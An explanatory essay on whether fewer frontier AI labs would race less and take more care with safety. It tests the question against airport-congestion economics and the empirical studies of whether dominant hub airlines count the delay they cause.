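# Does market concentration among AI developers internalize racing and safety externalities?

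## The question and the economic terms it uses

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a handful exist, and many people who work on AI safety worry about the competition between them, because a lab that fears losing its place may release a model sooner, or test it less, than it otherwise would. One argument is that this problem should ease as the number of labs falls. A firm that makes up more of an industry bears more of the damage it does to that industry, so it has a private reason to do less damage. With three labs instead of thirty, each would have more to lose from an accident that wrecked the whole industry, and might race less and take more care.

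Economists have already developed this idea for airports. An extra flight at a busy hour delays other flights, and an airline that operates most of them bears most of that delay. Brueckner (2002), in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, showed in theory that a monopoly airline takes all of the delay into account, while competing airlines consider only the delay to their own flights. Economists still dispute whether real airlines behave this way. The question is harder for AI labs because a lab that rushes causes more than one kind of harm.

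### Externalities, and how a firm comes to count them

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor and that nobody pays for. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, describes the textbook case of pollution, in which a polluter weighs the costs and profits of production but ignores the harm to a homeowner near the smokestack. Because the polluter's private cost is lower than the total cost to society, the factory produces too much. Actors internalize a cost when they bear it and so take it into account. A factory owner who lives next door and breathes the smoke internalizes a little of the pollution's cost.

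The standard remedy is a corrective charge. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do to others. If each tonne of a factory's output does $100 of harm to the neighbours, the tax is $100 a tonne, and the owner then takes the neighbours' losses into account. Where a firm already bears part of the damage, the right charge covers only the rest. Brueckner's example in Access Magazine (2009) is an airport with three identical airlines. Each airline should pay two thirds of the delay cost that one more of its flights causes, because it already bears the other third.

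Bargaining and single ownership can also get a cost counted, without a tax. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can bargain. A landlord can pay a polluter to cut back, and both come out ahead if the payment is smaller than the landlord's gain and larger than the polluter's lost profit. Helbling lists the conditions for this, which include clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no hidden information. Under single ownership, one party owns everything the damage affects. A polluter who buys the house by the smokestack has a reason to protect its value even without a tax or contract. The case for concentration in AI rests mainly on single ownership, with some help from bargaining, since a few labs can negotiate more easily than many.

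### Rivals, followers and market shares

How much a large firm holds back depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses its quantity while taking its rivals' quantities as given. For example, an airline drops a morning flight assuming that other airlines won't change their timetables. In leader-follower (Stackelberg) competition, one firm moves first and anticipates its rivals' responses. A hub airline, for example, works out how many flights other carriers will add before it drops the morning flight.

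Those other carriers may form a competitive fringe of small firms that each ignore their own effect on the market and expand whenever that is profitable. A carrier with two flights a day will take any profitable 8 a.m. departure, because its two flights barely change the queue. This distinction matters for the argument about AI because a Cournot firm that cuts back gets some relief from the damage, while a leader facing a fringe may get none if the small firms expand to replace what it cut.

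Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's output. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market split among four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600 points out of a possible 10,000. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. With shares written as fractions, the same market scores 0.26 and a monopoly scores 1.

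The index also has a direct reading for the question here. Suppose each firm counts a fraction of the industry's damage equal to its own market share, as in the simple Cournot case. Pick a unit of output at random. It comes from firm *i* with probability *s*ᵢ, and firm *i* counts the fraction *s*ᵢ of the damage that the unit does. The average fraction counted is therefore

Σ *s*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ = Σ *s*ᵢ² = HHI.

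In the four-firm market, which is well above the threshold for high concentration, firms on average ignore 74 percent of the damage they do to one another. Ordinary mergers do not change this much. ProMarket (2024) gives the example of a market with an HHI of 1,800, where a firm with a 15 percent share buys one with 10 percent and the index rises to 2,100. On the reading above, the average fraction of the damage that firms take into account rises from 18 to 21 percent. Concentration must be very high before firms take most of this damage into account.

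### Two external costs in AI

People who worry about an "AI race" often run together two costs that a hurrying lab imposes on others.

When one AI lab races ahead, it improves its own odds of leading the market and worsens its rivals' odds, which gives them reason to hurry too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, expresses concern in its charter about late-stage development becoming a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions.

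Safety risk is the chance of harm that all labs and the public share. It includes accidents, misuse and, at the extreme, a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, regardless of which firm was ahead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, represents both costs separately in one model. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and the labs compete over arrival dates for a commercial prize. Each lab bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Gan calls the part that falls on the other labs' stakes the hazard externality.

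The airport result resembles the hazard externality. An airline that causes delay harms everyone at the airport, including itself, and its own portion of the harm grows with its share of the flights. Likewise, a lab with a larger share of the industry's future profits loses more when a catastrophe ends them. In both cases, a larger share gives the firm more private reason for restraint.

Racing differs from congestion in the basic airport model because a lab gains when its rival falls behind, whereas an airline gains nothing when its rival's planes are delayed. Labs would still have that motive if their number fell from five to two. A merger of all the labs would remove it, and so would a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab at once so that none loses position by obeying it. Without either, a result about congestion gives little reason to expect that having fewer labs would reduce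 racing.

Part of the safety risk also falls on the public. Airline passengers who dislike delay will pay less for a ticket, so their lost time reduces the airline's revenue. But a person shown in an AI-generated intimate image without consent, one of the safety report's examples, may never have been a customer of anyone involved, so even a monopoly lab would have no automatic reason to count that harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for labs that do care about losses to society, and finds that this would make it easier for them to sustain a slowdown.

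### Where the claim appears in writing on AI

Vipra and Korinek (2023) state the idea most clearly in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. The paper's executive summary lists the harms of a concentrated market, including higher prices, inequality, lobbying power over regulators and the risk of a whole economy relying on one flawed model. It also lists a possible benefit, that concentration "may allow producers to better internalize any potential safety risks", including accidents and malicious use.

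Vipra and Korinek support this with an argument about racing, that competitive pressure might induce producers to deploy products faster and invest less in safety research. They do not argue that a lab with a larger share of the industry suffers a larger share of the damage, which is how internalization works at an airport. Their use of "internalize" covers both mechanisms, but evidence for one would not establish the other.

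In the body of the paper, Vipra and Korinek argue that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to "breakneck competition" because it would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. They also report the view of AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. Drawing on monopoly theory, they add that a monopolist restricts output to raise prices, which may be good if the product does harm. But they also argue that concentration could speed up development, because a few firms earning monopoly profits would have more money for building powerful models and more leverage over the suppliers of chips and talent. They do not recommend fewer labs, and want regulators to keep the market open to new entrants and to hold leading developers to high safety standards, much as with public utilities.

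Korinek and Vipra (2024) weakened the claim that market concentration helps internalize safety externalities as they revised their paper. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the draft they presented at a conference in April 2024, they still allowed that a monopoly held by a responsible firm might advance AI in a more controlled way. In the same passage they warned that concentration may reduce the incentive to take precautions, and in the abstract they called on regulation to internalize safety concerns. The November 2024 version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, no longer includes the sentence about better internalization. It keeps the concern that competing developers may cut corners on safety research to get ahead, and that if AI comes to pose serious risks, society may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market to stay safe. Korinek and Vipra published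 the paper in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

That is much weaker than the original claim. Someone can believe that competition erodes safety without believing that a large lab takes into account the risks it creates.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. Gan names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, but the other five are a fair list of the American frontier labs. Chinese labs are some months behind, and several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

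The five are not equally strong. Observers disagree about their order, and such rankings have not lasted long. On November 26 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, rated Anthropic and OpenAI about even, with annualized revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also saw a contest between those two but described OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap", meaning that it might have to raise money at a lower valuation than before. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis had expected Meta to overtake Google within six months and form a leading trio with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bu Shuqing (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

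Five equal labs would have an HHI of 0.20, and two equal labs would have an HHI of 0.50. If labs behaved like Cournot airlines, then even with only two equal labs, each would ignore half of the damage it did to the pair.

Economies of scale push the market towards few firms. Korinek and Vipra explain that training a foundation model is a large fixed cost and running it is cheap by comparison, so the average cost falls as use grows. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a lab with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a lab with one million has to recover $1,000. Economies of scope have the same effect, because one model can check computer code and plan holidays with little extra expense. Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. As this fixed cost rises, a market of a given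 size can support fewer firms. Parekh puts the commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, which is far beyond the reach of most possible entrants.

Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism specific to AI. A lab with better in-house models can use them to build the next generation faster, which may let a leader keep widening its lead.

None of this had produced a monopoly when Korinek and Vipra wrote. Their 2023 draft described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. Little more than a year later, sixteen labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many entrants lost money for years before a shake-out left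 one or a few survivors with large profits. Market growth works against concentration because a larger market can pay for more than one expensive model, but they thought it unclear whether the investment a frontier model requires or the profits firms expect from it would grow faster.

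## Why a dominant airline counts part of the delay it causes

Whether a few frontier labs would hold back out of self-interest depends on reasoning that economists worked out for airports. They began with roads, where a driver who joins a rush-hour queue slows everyone behind him but is too small a part of the traffic to have a reason to care. For decades economists applied the same theory to runways and recommended charging every flight for all the delay it caused. In 2002 Brueckner objected that airlines are too large for the comparison to hold. At the time, United and American each operated about 40 percent of the flights at Chicago O'Hare, and Delta operated over 70 percent of those at Atlanta, according to *Internalization of Airport Congestion* (Brueckner 2002), a companion paper that extends the result to a network of airports. An extra Delta flight at Atlanta therefore mostly delayed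 Delta's own planes.

### The cost of one more flight

Suppose that 50 flights use an airport in its busiest hour, and that one more would lengthen the queue enough to cost each of them another $100 in fuel, crew time and passengers' time. The extra flight then does 50 × $100 = $5,000 of damage, which economists call the marginal congestion damage. The new flight also waits in the queue, but its airline bears the cost of that wait however many flights it has, so the disagreement is only about the $5,000.

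Now suppose two carriers share the airport, one with 30 of the 50 flights (60 percent) and the other with 20 (40 percent). If the larger carrier adds the flight, $3,000 of the damage falls on its own planes and $2,000 on its rival's. It will add the flight only if the flight earns more than $3,000 after its other costs, so it ignores the $2,000. The smaller carrier would count $2,000 and ignore $3,000. In general, a carrier with a flight share of φ bears the fraction φ of the damage and ignores the remaining 1 − φ.

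The algebra is short. Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?*, reduce the original model to a single congested period with two carriers. In slightly simplified notation, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be their numbers of flights and *F* the total. Let *v* be what a flight earns before any congestion cost, and *c*(*F*) the congestion cost per flight, which rises with the total. Carrier 1's profit is

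π₁ = *v* *f*₁ − *c*(*F*) *f*₁.

Carrier 1 takes *f*₂ as given, which is the Cournot assumption. One more flight changes its profit by

*v* − *c*(*F*) − *f*₁*c*′(*F*),

where *c*′(*F*) is the amount by which one more flight raises the congestion cost of every flight ($100 in the example). The same flight changes the two carriers' combined profit by

*v* − *c*(*F*) − (*f*₁ + *f*₂)*c*′(*F*).

Carrier 1 leaves out only *f*₂*c*′(*F*), the harm to carrier 2. The marginal congestion damage is (*f*₁ + *f*₂)*c*′(*F*) and carrier 1's share φ is *f*₁/*F*, so carrier 1 leaves out (1 − φ) × marginal congestion damage.

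### How passengers' lost time reaches the airline

Passengers bear much of the $100. The airline might spend $20 on fuel and wages, while 100 passengers each lose time worth 80 cents, or $80 in total. An airline that cared only about money would seem free to ignore the $80.

A dominant airline can't ignore the delay it causes its own passengers, because delay lowers the fare they will pay. In the model, travellers care about a "full price", meaning the fare plus the value of the time they expect to lose. Someone who values a trip at $200 and expects to lose $15 worth of time will pay at most $185. If the queue lengthens and the expected loss rises to $16, the airline has to cut the fare by a dollar for that traveller and everyone else in the same position. Brueckner and Van Dender cite work by the economist Silke Forbes that found lower fares where airports were more congested.

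An airline can count part of the delay it causes even when its passengers could choose another airline. Brueckner showed this in a theoretical model of two airlines, each with its own hub. Some routes had only one airline, while on another route passengers could connect through either hub. Each airline counted the congestion from these contested passengers to the same extent as the congestion from passengers who had no alternative. That extent depended on the airline's share of flights at the congested airport, not on its market power over a particular group of passengers.

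### From one airline to very many

The share rule applies to every market structure from monopoly to perfect competition. A monopolist has φ = 1 and counts all the delay it causes. With *k* equal carriers in Cournot competition, each counts 1/*k* of the delay it causes. With many tiny carriers, each counts almost none of it, much as drivers on a congested road ignore the delay they cause others.

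Suppose a flight earns $10,000 before congestion, and each flight in the hour adds $100 to the congestion cost of every flight. Suppose also that passengers pay exactly what the trip is worth to them, so total profit measures the gain to everyone. The best number of flights is then fifty, because a fifty-first would earn $4,900 after its own congestion cost but add $5,000 to the costs of the other fifty.

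| Equal carriers | Share of damage each counts | Flights in the hour | Total profit | Toll per flight that brings back 50 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 50 | $250,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 67 | $222,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 75 | $187,500 | $3,333 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 80 | $160,000 | $3,750 |
| Very many | almost none | 100 | $0 | $5,000 |

With very many carriers, airlines keep adding flights until delays cancel out everything a flight earns. With two carriers, each ignores half the damage it causes, yet together they lose only 11 percent of the possible gain, because the first few flights beyond the best number do little net harm. The fraction of damage that firms ignore can therefore overstate the resulting loss. The size of the overstatement depends on how quickly the damage grows, and the straight-line cost used here rises fairly gently.

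### A lower toll for the larger airline

A toll can make up the difference if it charges each carrier for exactly the damage it would otherwise ignore. With *k* equal carriers, the toll is (1 − 1/*k*) times the marginal congestion damage, a formula that *Airport Capacity Allocation with Network Airlines* (Noto, 2013) gives in restating Brueckner's results. Carriers of different sizes need different tolls. At the airport with the 60–40 split, the larger carrier owes $2,000 for each peak flight and the smaller one $3,000.

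*Airport Congestion Management* (Brueckner, 2009) applies the rule to Atlanta. Delta, with more than 70 percent of the flights, would pay about 30 percent of the damage each flight causes, while AirTran, with around 10 percent of the flights, would pay 90 percent. The smaller airline would therefore owe three times as much for a flight that caused the same delay. Brueckner expected small carriers to fight such tolls fiercely, and called them "a political non-starter" in the lecture slides *The Economics of Airport Congestion*.

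The rule also raises a worry about competition, because it would give the lowest toll at the airport to dominant airlines, which already attract complaints about high fares. Brueckner replied that the objection is misplaced because the model already includes the airlines' power over fares. His reply applies to a fixed set of airlines, but not to a small carrier that leaves the airport, or never arrives, because its toll is three times its rival's.

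Morrison and Winston (2007), in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, estimated that a single toll for everyone would do nearly as well as share-based tolls. They used flight schedules and delays from 2005 at 74 American airports. Compared with existing landing fees, which depend on a plane's weight, share-based tolls would bring a gain of $2.7 billion a year, and charging every airline for all the delay from each flight would bring $2.5 billion. They made the comparison because they thought many operators would find share-based tolls "blatantly inequitable" and wanted to know what airports would give up by avoiding them.

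The gap is small partly because most delay at these airports fell on other airlines, so charging for all of it was mostly right. Charging airlines for the delay they imposed on themselves also did fairly little harm. Tolling a minute of delay that an airline imposed on others added about $38 to the gain, while tolling a minute that it imposed on itself subtracted about $10. An airline that already counts its own delay is near its best number of flights, so pushing it a little below that number reduces the gain only slightly.

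A uniform toll is a good approximation where airlines are small, but it can cut flights far too much where a few airlines already count much of the delay they cause. With the two equal carriers in the table, a toll of the full $5,000 would cut flights in that hour from 67 to 33. The total gain, including the toll revenue, would be $222,000, the same as with no toll.

### Why researchers compare delay with concentration

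If each airline counts its own share of the damage, the average fraction counted is the airport's HHI. At the 60–40 airport that is

Σφ² = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Airlines there count $2,600 of the $5,000 on average and ignore $2,400.

Morrison and Winston computed a similar average for each airport from its traffic in 15-minute periods. Across their sample it came to 33.1 percent. This figure assumes that each airline counts the delay to its own flights, so it doesn't measure how airlines actually behave. It was 21.5 percent at O'Hare and 20 percent at New York's LaGuardia. The airports where one airline would count all the delay were mostly airports with hardly any queue. Gary, Indiana, for example, was at 100 percent, but it had 255 commercial takeoffs and landings in the whole year, compared with about 403,000 at LaGuardia.

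Atlanta's figure was 33.4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the share Brueckner gives for Delta, because a carrier with 70 percent of the flights would bring the HHI to at least 0.49 on its own. Part of the gap probably arises because Morrison and Winston's main estimate treats commuter airlines as separate from the large carriers, even where a large carrier owns them. Whether two airlines take into account the delays they cause each other depends on who sets their schedules and who keeps the profit, which a table of market shares may not show.

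The link between the HHI and the damage counted suggests a test. Take two airports with the same number of flights, one with a dominant carrier and one with many small ones. If airlines count their own delays, the concentrated airport should have less delay. In his lecture slides Brueckner writes the test as a regression:

delays = α + β × concentration + γ × hub + δ × operations + other factors.

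The theory predicts that β is negative. The equation needs a separate term for hubs because a hub airline bunches its arrivals and departures so that passengers can change planes. This causes delay even if the airline counts all of it. Without that term, concentrated hubs could look badly managed when the airline has decided that good connections are worth the delay.

### When a large airline flies too little

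In the explanation so far, adding flights lowers fares only by lengthening the queue. But an airline with more seats to fill usually has to charge less for them even if the queue doesn't grow, so a large airline may hold back flights just to keep its fares up.

Brueckner's original model included this second motive. Noto explains that a monopolist that could charge each passenger the most they would pay would schedule the right number of flights. One that charges everyone the same fare still counts all the delay but schedules too few flights.

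The numerical example can include this effect if the congestion cost stays at $100 but each added flight also reduces what every flight earns by $150, because fares must fall to fill the seats. Demand is set so that 50 flights is still the best number. Many tiny carriers would now schedule 70 flights, three equal carriers 52 or 53, two carriers 47, and a monopolist only 35. The monopolist counts all the delay it causes but schedules 15 flights too few. In this example, the market with three carriers comes closest to the best number, and further mergers would make the outcome worse.

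*The Economics of Airport Congestion Pricing* (Pels and Verhoef 2003; published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2004) shows that if a regulator can set only one charge, the best toll is the congestion cost the airline ignores minus the subsidy that would stop it from holding back seats. For the two equal carriers in the example, that is $2,500 − $3,750 = −$1,250 per flight, so the regulator should pay them to fly more. Their toll is negative whenever an added flight lowers fares enough to cut each flight's revenue by more than it raises each flight's congestion cost.

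In a conference draft of the paper, Pels and Verhoef illustrated this with a hypothetical example of two identical airlines flying between two congested airports. Without a toll, each airline carried 1,862 passengers. A toll equal to the congestion that each airline ignored reduced this to 1,800 and lowered total welfare by about 1.6 percent, because the airlines were already flying too little. The best toll was negative, a large subsidy that raised each airline's passengers to 2,390 and welfare by about 9 percent. Pels and Verhoef concluded that a regulator in this position who can't pay subsidies should leave the airlines alone.

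Two separate instruments can avoid the conflict. Brueckner and Van Dender suggest a congestion toll at the airport and subsidies on the routes where airlines keep fares high. Silva and Verhoef (2011), in *Optimal Pricing of Flights and Passengers at Congested Airports*, propose a toll on each flight and a subsidy for each passenger, which would encourage airlines to fly fuller or larger planes without lengthening the queue.

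Market power also makes it harder to infer an airline's motives from its behaviour. A dominant airline that schedules few flights may be trying to avoid delaying its own planes or to keep its fares high, and both shorten the queue. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a monopolist's lower output could be good if AI does harm. In their argument, the monopolist produces less to keep prices high, so the argument would apply even to a firm that bore none of the harm.

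### Assumptions behind the result

The share rule assumes Cournot competition, in which airlines choose numbers of flights, not fares. Pels and Verhoef defended this assumption with studies of routes from Chicago, where American and United seemed to behave much as the Cournot model predicts. Silva and Verhoef cite later evidence against it, including a reanalysis of the Chicago data that allowed for differences between the two airlines' services. In that reanalysis, a model of price competition fitted some routes much better.

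Price competition weakens the result even if the airline fully understands that it delays itself. An extra flight also delays the rival's passengers, which leads some of them to switch to the airline that added it. Because that airline partly benefits from delaying others, it counts less than its own share of the damage. Silva and Verhoef calculate that an airline with 75 percent of the flights, which would owe 25 percent of the damage under the Cournot rule, should pay between 55 and 77 percent with the kind of competition found in Chicago. This means it counts only 23 to 45 percent of the damage itself. The more readily passengers switch between airlines, the less of its own congestion an airline counts. Of the airport models, this one is closest to racing, because one firm gains from another's trouble. In this model, a large market share restrains an airline much less than the simple rule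 suggests.

The rule also assumes that nobody refills the slots a large airline gives up. Joseph Daniel, who in 1995 was the first to notice that airlines might take into account the delays they cause themselves, argued that small carriers would refill those slots, leaving the large airline with nothing to gain from cutting back.

Another assumption is that damage falls on airlines in proportion to their flights. Large and small planes wait about equally long in a queue, but an hour's delay costs more for a full jumbo than for a commuter plane. If the smaller carrier at the 60–40 airport flies planes that cost twice as much to delay, delaying its 20 flights costs as much as delaying 40 of its rival's. The carrier with 60 percent of the flights then bears only 30/70, or 43 percent, of the damage. Market share is a good guide to how much of the damage a firm takes into account only if it measures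 what the firm stands to lose.

Finally, the basic model has no reward for going first. All flights in the peak hour suffer the same delay, and their order doesn't matter. *Airlines' Strategic Interactions and Airport Pricing in a Dynamic Bottleneck Model* (Silva, Verhoef and van den Berg, 2012) lets airlines choose when to join the queue, trading a shorter wait against a less convenient arrival time, but it still includes no reward for landing before a rival. If the first plane to land each morning won half of the day's business travellers, an airline with 60 percent of the flights would have a strong reason to depart earlier, even though its own flights bore 60 percent of the delay.

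## What flight data show about hub airlines and delay

Economists have studied American flight records for more than two decades and still disagree about whether the predicted link between concentration and shorter delays exists.

Brueckner included a first test in his 2002 paper. He related the number of delayed flights at 25 delay-prone American airports in 1999 to each airport's HHI, controlling for total traffic, rain and snow, whether a major airline had a hub there, and whether the government capped hourly flights. An airport whose HHI was 0.1 higher had about 1,700 fewer delayed flights a year. For comparison, about 26,000 flights a year from an average large airport arrived at least 15 minutes late, according to Bilotkach and Lakew (2019), in *Causes and Effects of Air Traffic Delays*.

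Bilotkach and Lakew repeated the test on the same 25 airports for four different years.

| Year | Change in delayed flights per year when HHI is 0.1 higher | Statistically different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −75 | no |
| 1999 | −2,805 | yes |
| 2004 | +2,551 | yes |
| 2009 | +2,220 | yes |

Brueckner's finding for 1999 holds up, including on most of the other measures of delay that Bilotkach and Lakew used for that year. But the 1994 data show no relationship between concentration and delay, and in 2004 and 2009 the more concentrated airports had more delayed flights. Twenty-five airports are very few for separating five influences on delay, so a handful of unusual airports can determine the result.

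Brueckner's comparison could also miss part of the effect. In theory, a dominant airline reduces delay mainly by scheduling fewer flights. But he compared airports with the same amount of traffic, so he could only detect whether airlines reduced delay by spreading their flights over the day.

### Why hubs make the effect hard to see

In *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays*, Mayer and Sinai (2003) used far more data, covering 66 million flights at more than 250 airports from 1988 to 2000. They measured delay as "excess travel time", the time from a flight's scheduled departure to its actual arrival, minus the shortest time any flight took on the same route that month. If the quickest flight took 90 minutes and another arrived two hours after its scheduled departure, the second flight's excess travel time was 30 minutes, about the average.

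Flights had less delay at more concentrated airports. When the HHI of the departure airport was 0.2 higher, flights took 1.3 minutes less. Going from an airport with the average HHI of 0.40 to one with a single airline would save 3.8 minutes per flight.

Hubs had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Flights leaving the largest hubs, where an airline serves more than 70 cities, took 7.2 minutes longer than flights leaving airports without a hub. Flights arriving at the largest hubs took 4.5 minutes longer. Most of the extra time fell on the hub airline's own flights. Compared with other airlines' flights at the same airport, they took up to 5.6 minutes longer when leaving the hub and 2.8 minutes longer when arriving.

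Mayer and Sinai attribute this to the value of connections. If a hub airline already flies to 50 cities, adding a flight to one more creates 100 new connecting trips, counting both directions. Bunching the flights keeps those connections short but creates a queue. At Dallas-Fort Worth in October 2000, the flights of the two hub airlines, American and Delta, were bunched into tall peaks through the day, while other airlines' flights were spread fairly evenly.

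Mayer and Sinai conclude that dominant hub airlines knowingly accept this delay and already internalize an appreciable part of the congestion cost. But a hub airline that ignored the delays its planes cause one another would also have long delays, since most of its flights are in the peaks. The fact that hub airlines suffer the delay therefore doesn't show whether they took it into account.

Hubs also complicate comparisons between airports, because the most concentrated large airports are mostly hubs. In November 2000 the HHI was 0.91 at Cincinnati and 0.72 at Atlanta, both Delta hubs, but only 0.29 at Boston and 0.22 at LaGuardia, which were not hubs. By Mayer and Sinai's estimates, flights leaving a large hub with an HHI of 0.7 take 4 minutes longer than flights leaving a non-hub airport with an HHI of 0.2. Hub status adds 7.2 minutes, and the higher concentration subtracts 3.2. A researcher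 who left out hub status would therefore think that concentration causes delay.

To separate the effects of concentration and hubs, researchers need airports that have one without the other. Examples include Chicago Midway, which had an HHI of 0.71 but no large hub, and Los Angeles, where two airlines had small hubs and the HHI was 0.19. But these airports differ from Atlanta and LaGuardia in many other ways, including their runways, weather and local demand.

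Mayer and Sinai dealt with part of this problem by comparing each airport with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as the runway layout. This reduced the estimated effect of concentration. An increase of 0.2 in HHI was associated with a saving of 0.3 minutes at the departure airport and 0.6 minutes at the arrival airport. They suggest these figures may be a lower bound, since this method discards all the differences between airports.

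Their data from 1995 onwards raise a further doubt. If concentration shortens the takeoff queue, flights should spend less time waiting at the gate or taxiing to the runway. When they broke each trip into stages, the concentration of the departure airport made no measurable difference to either. Nearly all of the estimated time saving came after takeoff, when flights had already left the queue. They caution that concentration at most airports changed little in those six years, which makes its effect hard to estimate.

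### Late by what standard?

In *Do Carriers Internalize Congestion Costs?* (2007, published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2009), Rupp showed that the answer can depend on how researchers measure delay. He used a random sample of about 505,000 flights from 1995 to 2004 to compare two measures of delay, excess travel time and lateness relative to the timetable.

The two measures differ because airlines pad their timetables. On the shuttle from Boston to LaGuardia in July 2003, the fastest flight took 40 minutes. Airlines scheduled 74 minutes for 8 a.m. departures, and those flights took within a minute of that on average. They had almost no delay measured against the timetable, but about 34 minutes of excess travel time.

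The table shows Rupp's estimates for an HHI that is 0.22 higher, which is one standard deviation in his data. An asterisk marks results that are statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

| What Rupp compared | Excess travel time: departure airport | Excess travel time: arrival airport | Late arrival: departure airport | Late arrival: arrival airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different airports | −1.2 min* | −1.1 min* | +0.2 min* | −0.3 min* |
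| Each airport with itself over time | −0.6 min | +0.3 min | +0.5 min | +1.2 min* |
| The same, with weather, time of day and other details of the flight | −0.4 min | +0.4 min | +0.4 min | +1.0 min* |

Rupp argues that lateness matters because passengers plan meetings and connections around the timetable, and few of them know the fastest time on their route. That is a good reason to use lateness as a measure of service. Excess travel time seems a better test of whether airlines internalize congestion, because a queue uses up fuel, crew time and passengers' time whether or not the timetable allows for it. However, excess travel time is measured against the fastest flight of the month, which may have had a strong tailwind or used a faster type of plane.

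Bilotkach and Lakew defend using lateness as the measure of delay. They reason that an airline that foresees its own congestion should allow more time in its timetable, so fewer of its flights arrive late. Lateness would then overstate how much airlines internalize congestion, so a researcher who still finds no internalization can be fairly confident in that result.

But competition also affects timetables. Ater (2007), in *Congestion and Market Structure in the Airline Industry*, found that airlines scheduled 1.7 fewer minutes for flights on routes where they had no competitor. If concentrated airports have more of these routes, their flights could arrive later relative to the timetable even without longer queues. Rupp's results fit this explanation. On routes with only one airline, excess travel time was 2 minutes shorter, yet flights arrived 0.4 minutes later relative to the timetable.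 Rupp himself attributes the later arrivals to the small airports that these routes usually include, where an airline needs longer to replace a crew or repair a plane. Bilotkach and Lakew, however, found no link between an airport's concentration and its scheduled flight times.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement. With his full set of controls, Rupp also found no reliable effect of concentration on excess travel time, the measure Mayer and Sinai used. His estimate for the departure airport is close to theirs, but his smaller sample leaves it too imprecise to rule out zero. The results conflict mainly at the arrival airport, where Mayer and Sinai found a reduction in excess travel time and Rupp found, if anything, a slight increase.

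Both sets of estimates rely on only a few large changes in concentration. The HHI changed by 0.22 or more between January 1995 and January 2004 at only three of the 35 busiest American airports. An airport's concentration usually changes because airlines merge, go bankrupt, or open or close a hub, and any of these can affect delays in other ways.

The researchers also disagree about what happens at airports without limits on traffic. During these years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped hourly flights at O'Hare, LaGuardia, New York's JFK and Washington National. All four had many competing airlines or at least two large ones, and they would probably have had longer delays without the caps. Mayer and Sinai therefore expected concentration to have a larger effect when they left these airports out. As they expected, the time saved by going from an HHI of 0.40 to a single airline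 rose from 1.1 to 1.6 minutes to 1.9 to 2.3 minutes. When Rupp left the same airports out, flights to more concentrated airports had significantly longer excess travel times.

The effects of loosening the FAA's caps are easier to interpret. At LaGuardia in 2000, airlines added so many flights that the airport soon accounted for about a quarter of all U.S. delays of more than 15 minutes, as the theory predicts for an airport with no dominant airline. O'Hare is more relevant to an industry with a few large AI labs. Delays there also rose sharply in 2002, until United and American agreed with the FAA to cut their schedules. Even under the share rule, each of the two would have ignored about 60 percent of the delay it caused at O'Hare.

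### Testing the schedules themselves

Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, used flight times to work out the landing and takeoff delays for every minute of busy days at 27 major American airports. With a queueing model, they divided the delay each flight causes into the part that falls on the same airline's other planes and the part that falls on other airlines. They then tested whether the actual schedules fit an airline that accounts for the first part or one that ignores it. According to Rupp, they rejected internalization at most of the airports.

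This approach avoids the problem of comparing hubs with other airports, but the result depends on whether the model's assumptions about what airlines and passengers want are correct. If a hub airline values quick connections more than the model assumes, the airline will seem to ignore its own delays when it has actually decided to accept them.

The method comes from Daniel's 1995 study of Minneapolis–St. Paul. Mayer and Sinai object that Daniel took the hub's peak times as given and assumed that other airlines wanted to fly at the same times. In their data, other airlines at hubs kept a fairly steady number of flights through the day and flew slightly less when the hub airline flew more. This matters because Daniel's argument that small airlines would refill the peak depends on their wanting to fly then.

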